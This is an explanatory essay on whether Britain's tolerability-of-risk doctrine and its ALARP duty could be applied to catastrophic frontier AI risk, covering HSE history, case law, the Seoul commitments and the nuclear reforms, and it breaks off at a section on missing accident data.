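# Can the UK's tolerability-of-risk doctrine be applied to catastrophic AI risk? The objections and the replies

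## What is the tolerability-of-risk doctrine, and how did it enter AI policy?

Tolerability of risk (TOR) is the framework that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses to decide how much danger from industry people should have to live with. HSE regulates safety at work and the risks that work creates for the public. It sorts those risks into three classes: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company whose plant poses an unacceptable risk must normally change the plant or stop running it. If the risk is tolerable, the company may keep running the plant but must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE wrote the framework for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and later extended it to all the hazards it regulates.

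In 2024 similar language appeared in policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sixteen companies promised to state which risks from their models would be "intolerable", and researchers described how an ALARP rule might work for risks below that threshold. It is harder to say whether a doctrine for reactors and chemical plants can govern a technology that might cause a catastrophe on a far larger scale. Answering that question requires a fairly exact account of the doctrine, which involves much more than the word "tolerable".

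### From Sizewell B to a general framework

The doctrine began with the public planning inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear stations workers and the public should tolerate. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand how regulators evaluated it.

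The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE invited comments on it and published them all. A second inquiry, under Michael Barnes QC, examined the document while considering a new station at Hinkley Point, and HSE then issued a revised version in 1992. In the revision, HSE recalled that the exercise had been unusual because people had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, some of whom said openly that public discussion would only stir up objections to things nobody really minded. HSE instead wrote for the general reader, because it believed that final judgements about a risk belong partly to the people who have to bear it.

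Other industries soon took up the approach, and HSE formalised this wider use in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which safety professionals know as R2P2. A draft published in May 1999 drew more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. HSE reported that the consultation had found no area in which the tolerability criteria would cause difficulty. That judgement was about British working life at the end of the 1990s, when nobody was asking about hazards from a data centre that could affect the whole world.

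R2P2 also has a narrower purpose than its reputation suggests. HSE wrote it to explain how HSE decides what controls to ask for, not as a manual for duty holders, HSE's term for the people or organisations that create a risk and are legally responsible for controlling it.

The doctrine is still in use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's stand-alone nuclear regulator since 2014, keeps tolerability "at the heart of" its approach in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). HSE said on a web page last updated in June 2025 that it was moving the framework from the 2001 document to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

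### Three regions and three kinds of test

For HSE, tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. In the nuclear document, HSE described an acceptable risk, by contrast, as one that people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". In R2P2 it added that society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk even though some of its members would never agree to take it. So a regulator who finds a risk tolerable permits the activity on certain conditions without declaring it safe.

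The framework is usually drawn as a triangle, with risk rising from bottom to top. The top is the unacceptable region, where HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Outright bans are rare. One of HSE's few examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily. Regulations of 1967 prohibited its manufacture and use because workers' exposure was so hard to control.

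The broadly acceptable region is at the bottom, where the risks are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for more precautions here, although the duty holder's legal obligation continues.

Most of the argument concerns the tolerable region in between. HSE expects three things for risks in this region. The risk must have been properly assessed using the best available scientific evidence or, where that is lacking, the best available scientific advice. The risk that remains after precautions must not be unduly high and must be ALARP. The duty holder must also review the risk periodically, in case new knowledge or techniques have made further reduction possible.

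A duty holder must reduce a tolerable risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty holder may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), which regulators treat as equivalent.

The three regions are regulatory policy, which helps inspectors decide where to direct their attention and how to respond to a shortfall. ONR is explicit that no law requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable. The ALARP duty to do what is reasonably practicable, however, is law and applies in all three regions, so anyone who borrows only the regions leaves out the legal obligation.

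R2P2 also contains an account of why the framework has this shape. HSE drew on research into how regulators decide such questions, which had found three "pure" criteria in use:

- An equity criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice it becomes a maximum risk to which nobody may be exposed, whatever others stand to gain.
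- A utility criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure, in money terms, with its cost. The regulator can tilt the comparison towards safety by demanding gross disproportion before it lets a measure go.
- A technology criterion is satisfied when the operator employs state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances.

HSE found problems with using any of them alone. Relying on equity can lead regulators to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. Utility places no upper bound on risk and leaves out ethical considerations, such as the belief that some hazards are simply wrong to create. A focus on technology can mean ignoring cost altogether, and HSE gave the example of a furniture factory required to keep its air as clean as a medicines plant's.

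The framework combines them. An equity test governs the upper region, so no amount of benefit to others can justify a risk above the limit. Below the limit, a utility test predominates, and technology-based standards supplement the other tests throughout. This matters for AI because an objection to one test may not apply to the others. Someone who doubts that anybody can put a monetary value on a global catastrophe might reject the utility test but could still accept an absolute limit or a requirement to use the best available controls.

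HSE also considered extreme harm when it objected that the utility test sets no upper bound. Among the risks that society regards as unacceptable, it included those whose consequences are too extreme to countenance, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". In principle, then, a very improbable hazard can fall in the top region if its consequences are bad enough, even though the doctrine's best-known limits are on probability.

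### The limits on individual risk

Those limits concern individual risk, the yearly chance that the hazard will kill one person in a stated relation to it. The person is usually hypothetical, such as someone who lives a certain distance from the plant and spends a certain amount of time at home.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Upper limit of the tolerable region, workers | 1 in 1,000 |
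| Upper limit of the tolerable region, members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Boundary of the broadly acceptable region, both groups | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE based these figures on the risks people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers, and reasoned that the limit for a member of the public near a hazardous plant should be at least ten times stricter. That gave 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which HSE thought did not worry people or change their behaviour, provided they got some benefit and somebody took proper precautions.

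Barnes had proposed a stricter figure for the public, 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk that anyone should tolerate from any large industrial plant, but adopted the Barnes figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it. Under the doctrine, regulators can therefore keep the outer limit where it is and still ask more of new plants, since they know that designers can do better.

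In R2P2, HSE repeated the limits but called them guidelines to be used with common sense and said they "rarely bite". Risks in most industries were far below the limits. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death for construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit. Hazards severe enough to approach the limits also tended to provoke wider public concern, which often decided whether the risk was acceptable before the limits were applied.

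Public concern could also be decisive when the risk to each person was tiny. Fire, explosion and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some deaths occurred where landlords had avoided cheap safety checks. HSE proposed a separate limit on the frequency of single accidents that could kill 50 people or more.

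So the ceiling plays a fairly small part in the everyday regulation of British industry. ONR says that most activities in the nuclear sector fall in the tolerable region, where the question is whether the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable. AI policy has so far adopted mainly the ceiling from this doctrine.

### "Deemed intolerable": the Seoul commitments

If AI policy borrowed from the doctrine, it did so in May 2024. At an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it chose the thresholds,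 give examples of intolerable situations, and set out how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. If no mitigation could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies' commitments contain only the top of the triangle. The companies promised to find further mitigations as needed to keep risks under the threshold. They did not promise to keep reducing a risk that is already under it, which ALARP requires. The commitments also set no lower boundary at which a risk becomes small enough to leave alone.

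The thresholds also differ in kind. HSE's limits are yearly chances of death, while under the Seoul text a company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that can include its home government. HSE faced a milder version of this in 2001, when many duty holders wanted to copy its method for their own use. HSE welcomed this, provided they recognised that a regulator applies the framework in a different context.

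The Seoul wording could plausibly have come from HSE, since the British government co-hosted the summit and its safety regulator had been writing about intolerable risk for more than thirty years. But the commitments don't mention HSE, tolerability of risk or ALARP, and no public record seems to connect the drafting with any of them.

The vocabulary could also have come from other sources. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that writers on risk management use the term "tolerability limits" and that NIST, the American standards body, uses "risk tolerances" in its AI guidance. The parallel agreement between governments at Seoul doesn't establish a link to the doctrine either. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, but the key word in that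 agreement is "severe". On this evidence, the commitments share language with the British doctrine, but there is no documentation that they derive from it.

### An ALARP tier for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, cite both the 1992 nuclear document and R2P2 in their work on risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a direct statement of how much risk is too much. An example would be a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

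A company or regulator could use one risk threshold or several, and many industries use two. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). No further reduction is necessary below the lower threshold.

Applied to AI, this would add a requirement missing from the Seoul commitments. A developer whose model fell below the ceiling would still have to look for further safeguards and adopt them unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. Koessler and colleagues note that ALARP may keep developers reducing risk in this way. They also report criticisms that it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation, and note that another rule could govern the middle tier instead.

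HSE says that benefits cannot justify a risk above the upper limit, in the unacceptable region. Koessler and colleagues reply that this can hold only when someone applies the limit, and that whoever sets it has to consider the activity's benefits.

The paper presents the two-tier design as common practice elsewhere and as a possibility for AI, but it does not campaign for ALARP. It recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt), and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for them.

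*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts established risk standards, which include ALARP among their methods for deciding what is tolerable, with frontier AI, where capability thresholds are the most common criterion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still recommends drawing on ALARP for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It suggests that ALARP might help assessors who face a tiny probability of an existential catastrophe and do not know how to score its severity.

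In January 2026 HSE's board noted that British safety law already requires duty holders to identify and manage workplace risks, including those from the use of AI (HSE, 2026). This duty concerns employers who use AI, and does not amount to a tolerability regime for developers whose models might endanger the world at large.

Even in the nuclear industry, where the doctrine originated, ONR does not use it for decisions about security, because the threat there comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose deliberate actions are not suited to numerical estimates. ONR assesses threats, targets and consequences qualitatively instead. When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it gave misuse by bad actors as its example of a risk for companies to examine. If AI regulators followed ONR's practice, they would not apply the doctrine to deliberate misuse, which is a good part of what worries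 them.

For the risks that remain, critics can raise four objections. There is no record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to estimate their frequency, so nobody can show which side of a limit a model falls on. The hazard keeps changing as developers build more capable models and people find new uses for them, so a judgement that was sound last year may not hold today. Limits on the yearly risk to one person suit a plant with neighbours but fit badly when everyone on earth is exposed at once. Finally, ALARP centres on weighing cost against risk, which is doubtful when the harm would be global and irreversible.

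## What does ALARP actually require?

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a coal mine worker killed by a falling rock. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it would have been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of the mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may omit the precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

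The *Edwards* judgment puts the burden of proof on the duty holder. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure goes ahead only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Under *Edwards*, it goes ahead unless the duty holder can show that the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would reduce. Most real decisions fall between the two extreme examples in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously too much, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously right.

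The judges gave no figure for "gross". HSE infers from one sentence of Tucker's in 1949 that the greater the risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit can be before it counts as gross, but concedes that no authoritative case has considered the question.

### Good practice comes first

Inspectors usually compare what a duty holder does with "relevant good practice", meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. They rarely do the weighing that Asquith described. HSE arrives at the standards by discussing them with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and other government departments. A duty holder who follows them is still under the legal duty, but need not work through the risks and costs again, because the people who set the standard have already done so.

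HSE warns that common practice is not necessarily good practice, so something an entire industry does may still fall short of ALARP. A stricter standard adopted by a few employers does not automatically bind everyone else, and HSE tells its staff not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. If the same approach were applied to frontier AI, the fact that every developer ran the same safety test would not prove the test was enough, and one developer's unusually strong safeguards would not automatically become the rule for its competitors.

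For a new technology there may be no good practice to follow. HSE then expects the duty holder to go as far as existing practice allows, ask what more could reduce the risk, and do it unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major chemical hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, summarised this as two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

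Cost-benefit analysis can help with the second question, but HSE does not let a duty holder rest an ALARP case on it alone, or use it to justify doing less than existing standards require. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton 2025), which the prime minister commissioned, found that nuclear operators routinely calculate how much a measure would reduce risk but seldom calculate its cost. Most of their ALARP assessments rely on qualitative argument, so Asquith's "computation" is usually a professional judgement.

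Anyone who does the calculation needs to know how large a ratio of costs to benefits counts as gross. HSE has no formula and says that inspectors must judge case by case. It does report rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from HSE's own submission to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, costs could be up to three times the benefits before a measure became unreasonable. For risks to the public, the factor was two for low risks and ten for high ones.

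HSE's inspectors of chemical plants and other hazardous installations use similar figures. HSE says in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that the factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable region. It is at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region, and a matter of professional judgement between the two. Yet in the withdrawn chemical guidance, HSE suggested 10 as an upper value at that same boundary, and said it was still unclear how the factor should change as risk rises.

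### A worked example

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. A new shut-off system would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the reduction of 1 in 10,000 by 50 deaths gives 0.005 expected deaths prevented each year, or one every 200 years.

To compare this with a cost, analysts use the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). This is the sum they assign to a set of small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. It isn't the price of any particular person's life. In R2P2, HSE put it at about £1 million in 2001, so the shut-off system's benefit is worth £5,000 a year. The most that the operator would have to spend depends on the factor:

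| Test | Factor | Most the operator must spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | 1 | £5,000 |
| Low risk to the public | 2 | £10,000 |
| Risk to workers | up to 3 | £15,000 |
| High risk to the public | 10 | £50,000 |

If the system costs £30,000 a year, the operator pays £6 million for each expected death prevented, or six times the VPF. That is too much to justify the system under plain cost-benefit analysis or with the factor for workers, but with a factor of 10 the operator has to install it. The higher factor seems right here, because R2P2 treats a 50-death accident as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, and the chance at this plant is exactly 1 in 5,000 before the system is installed.

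The result depends on an estimate of how often the accident would happen, and HSE accepts that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the accident is really ten times likelier than the operator thinks, both with and without the shut-off system, the benefit is £50,000 a year and the system passes even a plain cost-benefit test. If it is ten times less likely, the benefit is £500 a year and the cost is 60 times the benefit. HSE therefore wants duty holders to check whether their conclusion changes under different assumptions, as it would for this system, especially when they are using the analysis to refuse a measure.

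The sum also treats one accident that kills 50 people as equal to 50 accidents that kill one person each. HSE thinks that society minds the single large accident more and that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect this. The courts have not said whether duty holders must take such concerns into account.

### Whose costs, and whose risks?

Whether ALARP requires a measure depends on what counts as a cost or a benefit, as well as on the disproportion factor. HSE counts only the duty holder's own costs: installing, running and maintaining the measure, any output lost as a direct result, and any temporary shutdown. The duty holder must subtract whatever the measure saves. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure, because it wants the same standard for everyone. The law may be less uniform, though. *Looking Beyond ALARP* (Kletz, 2004) cites a legal textbook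 that quotes a judgment under which ALARP can require more spending from "more affluent employers". Under HSE's approach, a small AI developer could not reject a measure on the grounds that it has less money than Google.

Fingleton notes that ALARP does not explicitly include an activity's benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes stretched the word "trouble" to cover them when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep running. This matters a great deal for AI because, under HSE's approach, a developer could count its own lost output against a safeguard, but not the public's loss if the safeguard delayed medical discoveries.

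HSE has only limited power under ALARP to stop an activity altogether. It can reject a safety case, or prevent further work, if a design does not reduce risks to ALARP. But if the "very essence or ethos" of a business depends on that design, HSE says it could not stop the business by rejecting the design. It would have to ask how to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but they may be more common in AI, where the dangerous feature is often the capability the developer set out to build. A regime with an ALARP duty and no upper limit on risk could leave that developer free to proceed once it had taken every precaution that was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

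On the risk side of the comparison, HSE includes only risks that the duty holder can control or whose consequences it can mitigate. It also asks duty holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. HSE says that whether they should consider an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

Kletz, a chemical engineer, thought the restriction to one duty holder's risks was ALARP's most serious weakness, because a company can make its own site safer by moving the danger elsewhere. After an explosion killed 28 people at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the owners rebuilt the plant with a less hazardous process. But the new process used phenol, which another site had to make by a method at least as dangerous. In another case, the chemical company ICI was sending a dilute solution 200 miles by road. Sending a corrosive concentrate instead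 would take far fewer journeys, and Kletz calculated that this would prevent one death in an ordinary road accident every twelve years. ICI made the switch, although Kletz admitted that, strictly speaking, it had not done everything reasonably practicable to prevent injury from a spill.

HSE has two rules that partly address this problem. If a measure shifts the same hazard onto other people, the duty holder must subtract the added risk from the benefit. The duty holder should not adopt a measure that creates a different hazard worse than the original. Neither rule covers the workers at somebody else's phenol plant, because the duty holder does not control the risk there. The same gap would exist if an AI developer held back a model and its users moved to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

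### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

Economists object that gross disproportion can oblige a company to spend far more on a safety measure than the measure is worth. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, call this conflict with cost-benefit analysis "apparent" and set out to resolve it.

The argument for the economists' rule is that money spent on one hazard can't be spent on another. Kletz gave rough figures for what different British services and industries spent to save a life: up to tens of thousands of pounds in the Health Service, around a million on the roads, many millions in the chemical industry and hundreds of millions in the nuclear industry. When HSE became responsible for hospitals, its inspectors found oxygen pipelines below the standard they would have required in a factory. Hospital staff replied that the money for new pipes would save more lives if spent on patients.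 HSE didn't dispute this, but said the pipes could not stay as they were indefinitely.

This argument is strong where one budget pays for both. It is weaker for a private company, since a chemical firm that saves £30,000 on a shut-off system will not normally give it to a hospital. The argument also assumes that the £5,000 on the benefit side captures everything of value. If people would pay extra to avoid a disaster that wipes out a whole neighbourhood, an analyst could either raise the VPF or leave it alone and demand a higher factor. Kletz reports that the published value for preventing a death was £1.2 million on the roads and £2.8 million on the railways, and presumes that the difference reflects the public's greater aversion to rail accidents. To the extent that the factor stands in for value missing from the VPF, the conflict is only about where to count that value, and a broad cost-benefit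 analysis could reach the same answer as a narrow one with a factor of 2 or 3.

ALARP's burden of proof is harder to reconcile with cost-benefit analysis. When nobody can show convincingly whether a measure is worth its cost, cost-benefit analysis gives no reason to adopt it, but ALARP still requires the duty holder to do so.

Uncertainty is also one of the reasons HSE gives for weighting the comparison towards safety. Estimates of costs and benefits are imprecise, and errors lead to more unexpected deaths when the risk is high, so a factor that grows with the risk errs on the side of safety. This reasoning has some merit, since a factor of 10 would roughly cover the tenfold error in the shut-off example. But a factor meant to allow for ignorance should rise with ignorance, and HSE's rules of thumb make it rise with the estimated risk. HSE itself notes that uncertainty is generally greatest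 for unlikely events with severe consequences. An operator who estimates a very low probability for such an event may end up near the bottom of the tolerable region, with a factor of 1 or 2, even though the estimate deserves little trust. Many estimates of catastrophic AI risk would have this problem.

HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations have a separate rule, which does not depend on a multiplier, for cases where the uncertainty is large or the worst case would kill many people. In these cases, HSE expects the operator to adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face. It invokes the precautionary principle when two conditions hold. There must be good reason, from evidence or from a plausible account of cause and effect, to believe that serious harm might occur, however remote the chance. The science must also be too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule the measure out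 with confidence. This rule is probably the part of HSE's ALARP guidance that fits frontier AI best, and people who reduce ALARP to "cost-benefit analysis times ten" leave it out.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015), in *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, observe that ALARP and cost-benefit analysis seem to be opposite extremes, with ALARP the qualitative, holistic one. HSE's practice suggests that the gap is smaller, since inspectors use cost-benefit analysis as one input to an ALARP judgement. Alakbarli, Hamedanian and Guarascio (2023), in *ALARP in Engineering*, report a more troubling point from the same paper, that people learn what ALARP meant in practice only after an accident and a court ruling. HSE does say that the courts have the final word, but in established industries, recognised good practice and the regulator's review of safety cases give operators a fairly good idea in advance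 of what ALARP requires. Frontier AI developers have no regulator that reviews their models against an ALARP duty, and a court ruling after a global catastrophe would come too late to guide them.

Melchers, whose 2001 critique Alakbarli and colleagues also summarise, objects to how people reach these judgements. He argues that risk assessment always contains subjective elements, such as how familiar a hazard is and how people perceive its consequences, so the criteria should come from open agreement among free and knowledgeable people. HSE's procedures only partly meet this standard. Unions and trade associations help to define good practice, but HSE says that decisions about further measures at a particular site come from face-to-face discussions between inspectors and the duty holder. Neighbours do not take part in these discussions. The decisions may still be right, but the people exposed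 to a risk may never have agreed with the company and the regulator that it is ALARP.

### Are SFAIRP and ALARP the same?

Australia took the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) from British law for its Work Health and Safety Act 2011, and some people there believe that SFAIRP and ALARP are different legal tests. Alakbarli and colleagues report that Ale and colleagues draw a similar distinction, in which ALARP applies to the level of risk, while SFAIRP applies to being safe and so leans towards removing hazards.

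The Australian distinction describes a common mistake better than it describes British law. The only difference HSE recognises between the two phrases is that legal proceedings must use whichever one is in the relevant legislation. The worry behind the distinction is reasonable, because a company that thinks in terms of risk levels may calculate a number, see that it is below some target, and stop, without asking what else it could do, as a company that thinks in terms of precautions must. That company has misread ALARP as HSE uses it, since HSE expects good practice as a minimum whatever the risk estimate. The distinction is still a useful warning for AI policy, where developers already work with thresholds and could easily take "below the threshold" to mean "as low as reasonably practicable".

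### Two challenges in court

The phrase "reasonably practicable" has survived one serious legal challenge. A 1989 European directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to their work. The European Commission argued that Britain had not properly implemented the directive, because the 1974 Act requires employers to ensure safety only so far as is reasonably practicable. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007 (*Commission v United Kingdom*, C-127/05), so Britain kept its qualified duty. The ruling did not settle how large a disproportion has to be.

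*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) is more awkward for HSE. Knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire had lost hearing before 1990 from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) records that they relied on the common law of negligence and the Factories Act 1961, and that the Supreme Court found for the employers by three to two. Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's wording. In his view, an employer only has to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable.

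If Lord Mance is right, the law does not require gross disproportion, the most distinctive part of the *Edwards* test. The operator in the example might then refuse the £30,000 system by showing that its cost was merely disproportionate to a £5,000 benefit, which would be much easier than showing gross disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, attributes the remark to "the Court", but the passage he quotes contains the words "in my view". Fingleton reports disagreement over whether the remark is binding and considers the case law inconsistent, noting that some early decisions spoke only of precautions being "disproportionate". In guidance last updated in April 2023, twelve years after *Baker*, HSE still cites *Edwards* and requires gross disproportion.

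### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Parliament or ministers may settle the question before another court does. Fingleton's review, published in November 2025, concluded that the nuclear industry had come to apply ALARP too strictly, sometimes demanding ever lower risk for negligible benefit. In one example, a Hitachi-GE reactor design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of that type. Some inspectors objected, citing as good practice the 30-centimetre lifting limit used at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout, after the argument had taken a good deal of time and money.

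Cases like this are evidence of how people apply ALARP, not of what the test requires. HSE already lists as fallacies the beliefs that ALARP means continually raising standards and that it requires every possible control. Fingleton nevertheless proposed changing the test. He recommended regulations under which a measure would have to be proportionate, and a duty holder could refuse it without showing gross disproportion. The decision would take into account the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". Nail, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, says this test is substantively identical to one the firm had proposed to the review.

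The last item on that list would include society's interest in the activity among the factors to be weighed. This could change many decisions about AI, because developers could argue that almost any demanding safeguard holds back something desirable.

Fingleton also recommended that ministers direct the nuclear regulator to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. The legal duty to reduce risk now continues below that level, so the change would make it close to a legal stopping point.

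The government accepted the review's recommendations in principle, but its plan for this one is more cautious than Fingleton's. In March, it said in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, so that nuclear employers could more easily understand what the term means in practice. That suggests it will keep the phrase Fingleton wanted to drop. The government promised to consult by the summer, maintain the current level of protection, and finalise any changes before the end of 2026. In May, the King's Speech announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, which 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) describes as the intended means of implementing the review's 47 recommendations.

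*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. ONR has published a policy on relevant good practice, which emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. It has also consulted on its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge nuclear safety cases. The final version is expected in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

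The United States may go further and abolish a related rule, which requires nuclear operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ONR considers this principle broadly equivalent to ALARP. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed the change. Operators would still have to stay below the maximum doses, but they would no longer have to keep pushing doses down. AI companies agreed to the same arrangement at Seoul, with a limit on risk but no continuing duty to reduce risk below it.

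### What a proposal for AI would have to specify

Koessler and colleagues report the criticism that ALARP is vague. The dispute over gross disproportion supports this criticism, but it also shows where the vagueness lies, and someone drafting a rule for AI could remove much of it. If a safeguard would cost six times the estimated value of the harm it would prevent, a developer could refuse it under plain cost-benefit analysis but would have to add it under a gross disproportion factor of 10. Under Fingleton's proportionality test, the developer could argue that the safeguard would delay a useful product, and nobody could predict the result from the text alone. Under HSE's precautionary rule, the ratio might not matter, because nobody would trust the estimate enough to refuse a measure that looked reasonable.

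All of these have some claim to the name ALARP, and developers will prefer the least demanding version. Anyone who proposes ALARP for AI therefore has to state who must prove the case when the evidence is poor, what ratio of cost to risk reduction counts as grossly disproportionate, whether losing a model's public benefits counts as a cost of restricting it, and who decides what good practice is. HSE's existing figures can't simply fill these gaps, because HSE developed them for hazards such as reactors and chemical plants, and they offer little guidance on a harm that might include human extinction.

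## Can a risk be judged tolerable without an accident record?

To apply HSE's numerical limits, an assessor has to know roughly how often an accident will happen. For common dangers, such as falls on building sites, past deaths are a fair guide. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for that, so nuclear engineers estimate their frequency from smaller failures that have happened many times. Nobody has found an equivalent set of smaller failures for catastrophic AI accidents, and critics of the doctrine can argue that it can't be applied to AI without one.

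### How engineers estimate rare accidents

In its 1992 nuclear document, HSE describes probabilistic safety analysis, which other hazardous industries usually call quantified risk assessment. Engineers first list everything they can think of that might go wrong and release radioactivity. They then draw diagrams of how each failure might develop. A fault tree works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forward from one failure to its possible outcomes. A single reactor design involves many thousands of these sequences of events.

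The engineers put a probability on each step, using records of how often similar equipment has failed elsewhere. In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps supplying water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but experience, experiments and analysis suggest that the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that the pumps fail in a given year and the reactor then fails to shut down is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million. The engineers can calculate this figure without any record of the two failures happening together.

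Multiplying the probabilities works only if the two failures are independent. If a single event could both stop the pumps and damage the shutdown system, the true chance of both failing might be far higher. Assessors therefore look for common causes. They might ask for two emergency pumps, notice that one power cut would stop both, and then ask for one to run on steam.

HSE admits that the results are rough. The reliability records have many gaps, which engineers fill with judgement, and "no-one can be completely certain that nothing has been overlooked". Operators' misunderstandings of the plant are especially hard to allow for. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators misread the signals and suspended the emergency cooling. Such mistakes are too rare to give a reliable rate for a particular design, but analysts can still set an upper limit and say which of two designs is safer.

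In 1988, HSE calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release from a nuclear plant was about 1 in a million a year. To allow for what it could not quantify, it put the true figure between that and 1 in 100,000. In the 1992 revision, HSE warned readers not to take a number like 1 in a million literally, but to read it as meaning that the accident was about a hundred times less likely than dangers people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident this year.

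The designers of the first nuclear stations did not have even these rough figures. They had no method for calculating the risk of plant failure, so they made the equipment extremely robust and added several layers of protection wherever they thought something might fail. A technology can evidently be made safer before anyone can measure its risk. But those designers knew they had to prevent the escape of radioactive material, and they understood a good deal about how it could happen.

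### What is missing for AI

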